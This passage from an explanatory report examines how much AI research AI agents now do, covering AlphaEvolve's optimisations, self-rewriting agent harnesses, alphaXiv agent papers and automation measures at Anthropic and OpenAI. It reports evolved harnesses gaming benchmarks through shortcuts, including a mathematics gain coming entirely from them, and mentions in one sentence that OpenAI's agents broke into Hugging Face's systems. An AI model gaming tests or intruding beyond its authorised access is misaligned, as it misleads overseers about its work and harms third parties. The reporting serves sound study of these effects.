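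Anthropic denies this. It says that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

Much of the dispute disappears if we ask separately whether the finding is true, whether it is new, and who deserves credit. Mestre's group reports seeing the repeats too, which makes it more likely that they are real. Both sides could be right about novelty, since Anthropic is talking about published work and Mestre about what specialists knew. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many in the field knew about these systems.

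Credit is harder to settle. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the agents didn't learn about the repeats from Mestre's chats. Public sources could still have helped them, because patent applications normally become public after 18 months, though it isn't clear whether this one mentions the repeats. Anthropic hasn't described the exact prompts it used. Publishing them with the agents' full logs would show how the search reached these viruses, but not everything the model absorbed in training. Researchers could also give the same task to another company's model that had never had access to Mestre's work. If that model also found the repeats, it would show that the search doesn't require inside knowledge.

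Kirgis and colleagues used papers that weren't public yet, to guard against models having already seen the results in training. Two of the Kosmos runs also reproduced findings that were unpublished when its models were trained. This method assumes that unpublished work stays out of the training data, but scientists who paste their drafts into a chatbot have to trust the company's assurance that it won't train on them. Mestre is now moving his projects to other companies' models.

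### Nearly a thousand agents on alphaXiv

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 research agents on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. People chose the broad themes, models and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, ran computational experiments and published 936 studies with code and data. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* lists further training of language models after their initial training among the main topics, so much of the work was research on AI.

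The Russian-language article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports that the organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by humans. Two AI judges scored the papers without being told which were which.

| Average score out of 10 | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
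| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The rigour scores probably overstate how rigorous the agents' work was. The judges worked from the text, and a paper can describe a careful experiment that its code doesn't carry out. One laboratory started a journal in which AI reviewers also ran the code, and they caught errors that reviewers reading only the manuscripts had missed. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when reviewers checked important criticisms against the code and data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. The article doesn't make clear whether this means the paper's conclusion or the reviewer's, but either way, someone relying on the text alone had reached the wrong answer about half the time. These were disputed cases, so the error rate across all 936 studies could be much lower.

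AI judges may also prefer text that reads like their own. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) cites a 2024 paper titled *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*. If the alphaXiv judges shared this bias, the agents' true lead on rigour is smaller than measured, and their true deficit on novelty is larger.

A different measure of novelty suggests the same thing. The organisers found that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Such a large difference is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, unless the judges gave most papers similar marks. Without human direction, the agents tended to choose small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found the same weakness in five papers by another system. AI reviewers marked those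 papers low for novelty, though nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions either.

It is also easy to overrate an idea's novelty before anyone has carried it out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects.

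The alphaXiv agents often publicly withdrew mistaken claims before publishing, reported negative results as readily as positive ones, and found substantial errors in papers written by people. But the organisers' report hasn't been peer reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

People still had to decide which results deserved attention. At two hours per paper, sorting all 936 would take one person 1,872 hours, or about eleven months of full-time work. Two hours might be enough to read a paper and look at its code, but not to repeat a long experiment.

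### Whether checking becomes the slowest step

In computational research, properly checking an AI system's claims already takes people longer than the system takes to produce them. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis. At that rate, redoing a separate analysis for each of the 55 data statements in the three Kosmos reports would take 110 hours, while a run that produces three or four reports takes at most 12. Making Kosmos ten times faster would cut the combined time only from 122 hours to about 111. Edison's collaborators estimated that a run does about six months of research, but they didn't subtract the time needed to check the results.

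A-Lab is a more extreme case. Its robots worked for 17 days, and the correction took more than two years to be published. Much of that time was surely spent waiting for critics to write and reviewers to respond, and nobody was checking full time. But other scientists had to decide throughout whether to build on the claim.

A laboratory doesn't have to check every claim and can start with the few that would change what it does next. In the worked example, only the 88 hits needed a repeat. The danger is that people choose what to check by how convincing a paper looks, and AI models are good at making papers look convincing.

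Agents can also do part of the checking, such as rerunning code and comparing claims with records, and a program can verify the logic of mathematics written in Lean. Agents have been less reliable at repeating other people's research from scratch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that no agent tested on PRBench, a benchmark of physics papers, reproduced a paper from start to finish, although those models are now out of date. As agents get better at this, the slow parts of checking will probably be repeating laboratory experiments, which takes as long as the original work, and human judgement about whether a result is new and worth having.

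AI research is easier to check than most fields. If an agent claims to have made training cheaper, engineers can train a model with the new method and measure the result. They don't need to know whether the idea is original. This check uses more computing power than expert time, so a shortage of reviewers would probably slow AI research less than it slows biology or materials science.

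## How discoveries make AI better

A discovery can make AI cheaper to train or run, give models something better to learn from, improve a harness, lead to better chips, or earn money that buys more compute. These effects take very different amounts of time. An agent can start using a new harness within minutes, but a new chip takes years to reach a data centre.

### Faster software at Google

The clearest production results come from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Training a Gemini model involves multiplying matrices too large for a chip to process in one piece. A small program called a kernel splits them into tiles, and the fastest tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers used to write rules by hand for choosing the size, or run a new search whenever the shapes changed.

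Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the tiling rules. The scorer timed each candidate rule on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes collected from real use. The researchers kept the other half to test whether the winning rule also worked on new shapes. AlphaEvolve could change only the tiling, so a bad candidate might be slow but would still give the right answer. This work did not use AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices.

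The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Together, these figures give the kernel's share of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, of its own time. If that shortens the whole run by 1%, the kernel's share must have been

0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only 5%.

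A 1% saving is also small compared with the normal pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ordinary progress produces the same saving in

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(3) ≈ 3.3 days

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, at which a saving of this size takes four days. A hundred such savings would equal about eleven months of progress at the faster rate, but each would need another piece of code with room for improvement. AlphaEvolve also saved the engineers time. The search took days, compared with weeks or months by hand (Google has given both figures), and the engineers could work on something else.

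AlphaEvolve's other large saving concerns how Google assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if half of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

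The last two terms lower the score least when *c* and *m* are equal. If the job would take half of a machine's processor and half of its memory, the machine scores −3. If it would take 25% of the processor and 75% of the memory, the machine scores about −4.3. The formula therefore gives higher scores to machines that the job would fill evenly, which leaves less capacity stranded.

Google tested the formula in a simulator and then used it across all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google runs much more than AI on those machines, so only part of this helps AI research. The saving continues but doesn't grow, so another gain of the same size would require another discovery.

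Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models rely on, up to 32.5% faster for one model configuration that Google uses for inference. The effect on the whole model depends on the kernel's share of the running time. If that share were a fifth, the model would take about 5% less time to run. Faster inference can benefit AI research sooner than faster training can, because a company can run more research agents on the same machines without waiting for a new model.

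### Production results from 2026

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days it had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Spanner, one of Google's databases, writes to storage by 20%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the model's quality improved.

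Klarna's gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already optimised their code heavily. At a threefold yearly rate of progress, doubling the speed would take more than seven months, but Klarna may mostly have been catching up with leading AI companies. These accounts come from Google, which sells the product, and they give few details of how the gains were measured.

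In 2025, Novikov and colleagues wrote that the gains from this loop were moderate and took months to arrive. AlphaEvolve benefits from a faster training kernel only after Google has trained the next Gemini model.

### Practice tasks and synthetic data

Cheaper training doesn't help much if a model has nothing new to learn from. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly replaced internet data with synthetic data, training material that a model produces. The model attempts many problems and learns from whether each attempt succeeds.

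Agents can write the problems too. For example, an agent could take a working program, delete one function and keep its tests. The model in training tries several times to restore the function, a scorer runs the tests, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write a solution, and the successful attempts can also become training data for another model.

The task has to be at the right level of difficulty. Many training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task with each other, so they learn nothing if all the attempts succeed or all of them fail. If the model succeeds with probability *p* and makes eight attempts, the chance of getting a mixture is

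1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is 99% when *p* is 0.5, but only 8% when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. As a model improves, it therefore runs out of useful practice tasks, so an agent that can keep writing harder ones becomes more valuable.

The results of long searches can also become training data. Novikov and colleagues propose training later Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that those models could produce similar work in fewer attempts. A new search would then start from a better model.

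An agent can also tune post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. It could change the mixture of practice tasks or how the scorer rewards partial success, train a small model, measure the result and try again. This resembles AlphaEvolve's search, except that scoring each candidate requires a training run. Inventing a new technique is harder, as Owen and Bye's test showed.

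Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. They suggest that developers could shorten this delay by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, but they don't know how far that approach can go.

The scorer is again the main limit. A model trained on faulty tests learns to satisfy them, and that behavior is stored in its weights, where it's harder to find and remove than a bad line of code. Chan and colleagues also note that training in fields like biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback, so models may get better at AI research sooner than at most other sciences.

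### Agents that rewrite their own code

A harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this repeatedly. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

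The system starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. A new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

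On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of shorter tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were practical, such as viewing selected lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best one.

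In a comparison run where the original agent did all the rewriting, gains tapered off early, which suggests that the later agents had become better at rewriting as well as at solving tasks. But the language model inside the harness never changed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it limits what the system can achieve. One run took about two weeks.

The new harness also worked with other models. It raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 33% with OpenAI's o3-mini, so a company could keep some of these gains when it replaces the model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

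Later systems have reached higher scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let an agent compare its failures across tasks and study how agents from other branches of the archive handled the same task. This raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a procedure written by people to decide what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system edit that procedure too. This brought no clear advantage in coding, where the Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as with the Darwin Gödel Machine. It helped more in other fields. In predicting which papers a conference would accept, the improved agent was 71% accurate, compared with 63% for an existing reviewer designed by people. The first agent scored 0%, but only because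 it gave its answers in the wrong format.

*Hyperagents* tested whether an agent can get better at making improvements in general. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them build graders for mathematics solutions. Within 50 attempts these agents made substantial progress, while the original agent's median gain was zero. The evolved agents had carried over useful techniques, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. But the language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, and the researchers say they haven't shown that the improvement speeds itself up.

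### How much of a harness gain is real

An evolved harness can score higher because it has memorised features of the test, or because it spends more compute on each task. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these causes. They run the original harness with as much compute as the evolved one uses, and they run the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts removed. This splits the gain into three parts:

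gain = overfitting + extra compute + remainder

The drop in score when the shortcuts are removed measures overfitting, and the original harness's gain from the larger budget measures the effect of extra compute. A better design accounts for at most the rest of the improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

| Model | Task | Gain | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
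| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Simulated household chores | 100 points | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mathematics | 48.6 points | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Creative associations | 37.9 points | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | Software repair | 27.1 points | 23% | 23% | 54% |

In the household example, the harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, including a list of where objects usually are. It completed every task used in the search without ever calling the language model. Across the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%, so better design accounted for at most 32%.

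The Opus 4.8 result matters most for the feedback loop because a strong model was rewriting its own harness. All of the model's gain in mathematics came from shortcuts, and it did not improve at software repair.

Trying a task several times can work better than rewriting the agent's harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave both methods the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Without access to the tests, three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness. Making five attempts and letting the model choose one raised this to 72.3%, while rewriting the harness lowered it to 67.4%. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to work out, rewriting the harness beat repeated refinement of the agent's attempts by 80%, probably because the games are long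 and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback.

Some gains carry over to new tasks or models. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a method that allows only harness changes that aren't tied to a particular task. With GPT-5.4, a harness evolved on 50 tasks raised the score on 450 others from 51.6% to 60.4%. That 8.8-point gain is about three quarters of the 12-point gain on the original 50. In *SelfSearch* (2026), harnesses evolved with one model raised a different model's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 2 to 4 points.

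Even real improvements can have drawbacks. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen evolved agents and found that all of them could no longer solve some tasks they had solved before. Most of the gains in reliability also made the agents more expensive to run.

According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), models of intermediate ability gain the most from an evolved harness, and the strongest models benefit mainly on long, complex tasks. Research projects are long and complex, so an evolved harness could still help the strongest models with them. But a harness for open-ended research is hard to score, and when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness, it didn't fix the underlying problems.

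### Chip design

A chip begins as code that describes its circuits. Software turns that code into a layout, which a factory uses to make the chip. AI can help with the code and the layout. At both stages, a program can measure a circuit's size and power use and check that it gives the right outputs.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a TPU was a small change that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve therefore let the engineers learn of it earlier, but may have added little or nothing to the finished chip.

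By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said that one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs was so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went directly into the next generation of the chips. Google didn't say how much faster the chip would be or how much power the design would save, so it's hard to tell how large the contribution is.

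Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Suppose designing a chip takes 18 months, and making it and installing it in data centres takes another 18. If AI halved the design time, the chip would be in use after 27 months instead of 36, a speed-up of a third. Even if design took no time, making and installing the chip would still take 18 months.

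The delay also limits how often the loop can repeat. Within a year, a better kernel can help train a model that searches for the next one. In the example, more than two years would pass before the first AI-designed chip ran a research agent. But a good circuit has one advantage over a good kernel, because every copy of the chip benefits from it for as long as the chip is in use.

### Revenue that buys compute

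A discovery can also help AI indirectly, by earning money. When a discovery makes a model more useful, customers buy more of it or pay more for it. Some of the revenue covers the cost of serving those customers, and the company can spend the rest on chips, electricity and data centres for research. The extra compute allows more experiments and larger training runs, which can make the next model even more useful.

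Google has started doing this with AlphaEvolve. The company announced a version for selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*), and the system became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to the post. Google can therefore earn money from discoveries unrelated to AI, such as the delivery routes that AlphaEvolve made 10.4% more efficient for FM Logistic.

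The delay varies because a company can rent spare machines quickly, but building a data centre takes much longer. Investors can shorten this delay by paying for compute before the revenue arrives, and they already do so on a large scale. Chan and colleagues say that leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

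Extra revenue helps little when there are few chips left to buy, and if several companies compete for them, part of that revenue just raises the price. Competition can also force a company to pass its savings on to customers. This route also requires more compute from outside, so it can speed up AI progress without making it self-sustaining in the sense used here.

### Discoveries in other sciences

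Most discoveries in biology don't make AI better. If the drug ripasudil turned out to treat sight loss, that wouldn't make Gemini cheaper to train. The drug could earn money, but only after clinical trials, and much of that money might go to companies that don't build AI. Laboratory results can also become training data, but they accumulate slowly and would probably make models better at biology before they helped with AI research.

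Materials science has a more direct route to better AI, since a better material could lead to faster or cooler chips. AlphaEvolve made a model that calculates the forces between atoms run about four times as fast for Schrödinger, a company that simulates molecules and materials. It also greatly sped up Substrate's simulations of how chipmakers print circuits with light. These gains make the search for new materials and manufacturing methods faster. Someone still has to make a promising material, test it, adapt a factory to it and design chips that use it, so a new material probably takes many years to improve AI.

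Energy research could help AI if electricity limits how many data centres companies can run. AlphaEvolve improved a model that plans how to operate a power grid, raising the share of workable solutions from 14% to more than 88%. AI would benefit only if grid operators adopted the model, it freed up usable power, and data centres got some of that power.

The table compares the routes. The gains use different units, so they can't be ranked by size.

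| Route | Best measured gain | Delay before AI benefits | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | 1% less training time for Gemini; double the speed for one Klarna model | Days to find, then months to train the next model | The code's share of training time and the chip's maximum speed |
| Better use of machines | 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Short once Google adopts the new rule | The amount of idle capacity |
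| Faster inference code | Up to 32.5% for one FlashAttention kernel | Short, with no new training needed | The kernel's share of running time |
| Training methods and data | 15% of the gain from a human technique, in Owen and Bye's test | Days to months for post-training; three months or more for some full runs | Reliable scorers and tasks of the right difficulty |
| Harnesses | 8.8 points on 450 new tasks, in *HarnessCompass* | Up to about two weeks to evolve, then almost none | The ability of the model inside |
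| Chip design | A circuit in Google's next TPUs, with no published size for the gain | Years | Manufacturing time and physical limits |
| Revenue | No separate measurement for AI discoveries | Short for rented machines; years for new data centres | Demand for AI and the supply of chips and power |
| Biology, materials and energy | Fourfold faster simulations at Schrödinger, a gain for chemistry rather than AI | Probably many years | Experiments, factories and adoption |

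## How much AI research AI now does

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the shorter research tasks that staff give them. AI progress has sped up much less than you might expect from those figures. Companies mostly report activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time, because it is easier to count than better ideas or models.

### Most of the code and a quarter of the tasks

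Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company added to its shared codebase. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%, according to Anthropic. The figure covers lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, since the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

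Most of Claude's code is additional code rather than a replacement for what people used to write. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, it produced

0.8 × 8 = 6.4

times the engineer's entire old output. At most one of those 6.4 parts replaced code that the engineer would have written at the 2024 pace, and the other 5.4 are extra.

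Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But some of the code is probably longer than it needs to be, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Claude's code seems to work more often than it used to. On the most open-ended tasks, the share of sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without correction rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, although a Claude model judged the sessions and the mix of tasks changed over time. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, though not all agree. Claude also reviews every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code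 and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

Anthropic's automation index covers more than coding. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned a level on Epoch AI's scale.

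This produced the August figure of 26% at level 4, up from under 1% in February. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds must have been at level 3, under close human direction. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 26% as work that Claude drives, but even at level 4 a person sets the task and supervises it.

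The underlying change may also have been more gradual than a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If most tasks were near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement in the model would have pushed many of them into the next level at about the same time. The next few updates could show another large jump or almost none, depending on how many tasks are close to the next level now.

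Using Claude as both investigator and rater is a bigger problem. A model may overrate work by a similar model, and its ratings rely only on what people wrote down. If an engineer repairs an agent's output without recording the repair, the records may show only a request and a finished result, which looks like level 4. Engineers could measure this error by rating a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then comparing the two sets.

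### What agents finish without help

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

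A November update gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents working alone succeed. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely between kinds of work, and the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two of them.

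| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Agents are good at monitoring and explaining things but much less reliable at building them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the same pattern in broader categories, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

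This spread makes the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers can change what they delegate. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, and succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code for finished models. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to four tenths, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI acknowledges that part of its reported gain may have come from this kind of shift. Changes in what researchers delegate could also hide progress, if they give better agents harder work. Success rates for a fixed mix of tasks would show how much the agents themselves have improved.

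In its September analysis, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. An agent's failures are probably harder to recognise than its successes, because research code can run and still do the wrong thing. If so, the true success rates are lower than the reported ones.

Agent use has grown much faster than the success rates. In October the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at customer prices, 62% more than in September, and a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day. Each researcher ran an average of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). An agent workday is eight hours of running time,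 whether or not the agent finds anything useful.

### Tests with a fixed task

A controlled test gives every model the same tasks, so changes in the work don't affect the results. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The last increase was eightfold, or three doublings in twelve months, which fits the doubling time of roughly four months that Anthropic cites. Earlier, the time horizon doubled every seven months.

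METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that a model fails about half of the time, and it must know how long they take skilled people. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, scored "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks are slow to make. If three experts each do a 40-hour task to establish how long it takes, one data point requires 120 hours of expert work.

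An agent with a 16-hour time horizon also can't necessarily take over two days of a researcher's job. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% time horizon on that work was probably around two or three hours. That is less than a fifth of the figure for Mythos Preview months later. The comparison is rough, because it involves different companies' models and OpenAI estimated the human times instead of measuring them. But real tasks are plausibly harder, because they depend on a company's own code and on unwritten decisions, and they often lack a test that shows when the work is finished.

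Other benchmarks have become saturated as well. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published results, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. AI companies still have difficult internal tests. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Anthropic runs a test that is closer to AI research. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

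Claude is now far better than a person at this task, at least within a working day. The figure of 52 means little by itself because it depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already removed most of the inefficiency from production code. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

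The test also suits automated search because it has a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could advance rapidly at this sort of optimisation but not at other kinds of algorithmic improvement, which would slow the feedback loop. A benchmark made of optimisation tasks couldn't detect that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues more generally that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated.

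### Choosing what to try

Agents contribute least to deciding what research to do. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. For the November update, the company asked researchers where the core ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pre-training (the initial training on text) credited every core idea to people, although models had helped carry them out.

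The answers changed slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as the update. Pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts can't be used to calculate a percentage, because they come from only a few people and it is easy to misremember who said what in a long conversation. They suggest that agents now contribute at least something to the ideas in pre-training, one of the most important parts of the work.

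Infobae also reports complaints that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality output that people have to review closely before using it in a larger experiment. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents on ideas for long.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, in sessions from January to March 2026. It showed Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

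The human had gone wrong at every one of these moments, so 64% is less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the human's next step had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Put together, the two results give an idea of how good a researcher has to be to beat the model. If a share *q* of a researcher's decisions are detours, the model would make the better choice more than half of the time only if

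0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) > 0.5

which requires *q* to be above 0.68. A researcher would have to take a detour at more than two thirds of such decisions before it made sense to let the model choose every time. Very few researchers can be that bad. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, especially when somebody is already stuck.

This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found when they gave agents whole research questions. The agents did the engineering well but chose poorly what to pursue. But the scores on the detours rose by 13 percentage points in about five months. Anthropic gives only a single figure for the strong moments, which are the harder test, so it isn't clear whether those scores are rising too.

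### An open problem in AI safety

The most striking result for agents working on their own comes from AI safety. People may one day have to train models that know more than they do, and would then be unable to correct all of a model's mistakes. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They train a stronger model on the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and measure how much of its own ability the stronger model still shows.

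The problem has a convenient score. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The share of the gap that a training method recovers is

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents then recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings over a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

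The agents had far more time than the human researchers. Two people working 40 hours each would have put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. If the researchers had continued for ten weeks, they would surely have recovered more than 23%, though perhaps not 97%. The extra hours may not matter to a company, since the agents can run in parallel and cost about $22.50 per hour.

More importantly, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. Hundreds of hours of search against one score tend to find methods that suit the particular models and data in the test, and some of the 97% probably came from this. Two researchers with a few days would have had less opportunity to fit their method to the test, so the human figure may be less inflated. A fair comparison would measure both methods on the larger models. As it stands, the experiment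 is good evidence that agents can run a long search on a well-defined safety problem, but weak evidence that they have improved the safety of real systems.

The number of working weeks that OpenAI staff recorded on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and to researchers moving from other work, and says that growth picked up after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its safety monitoring researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

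### What researchers think the agents are worth

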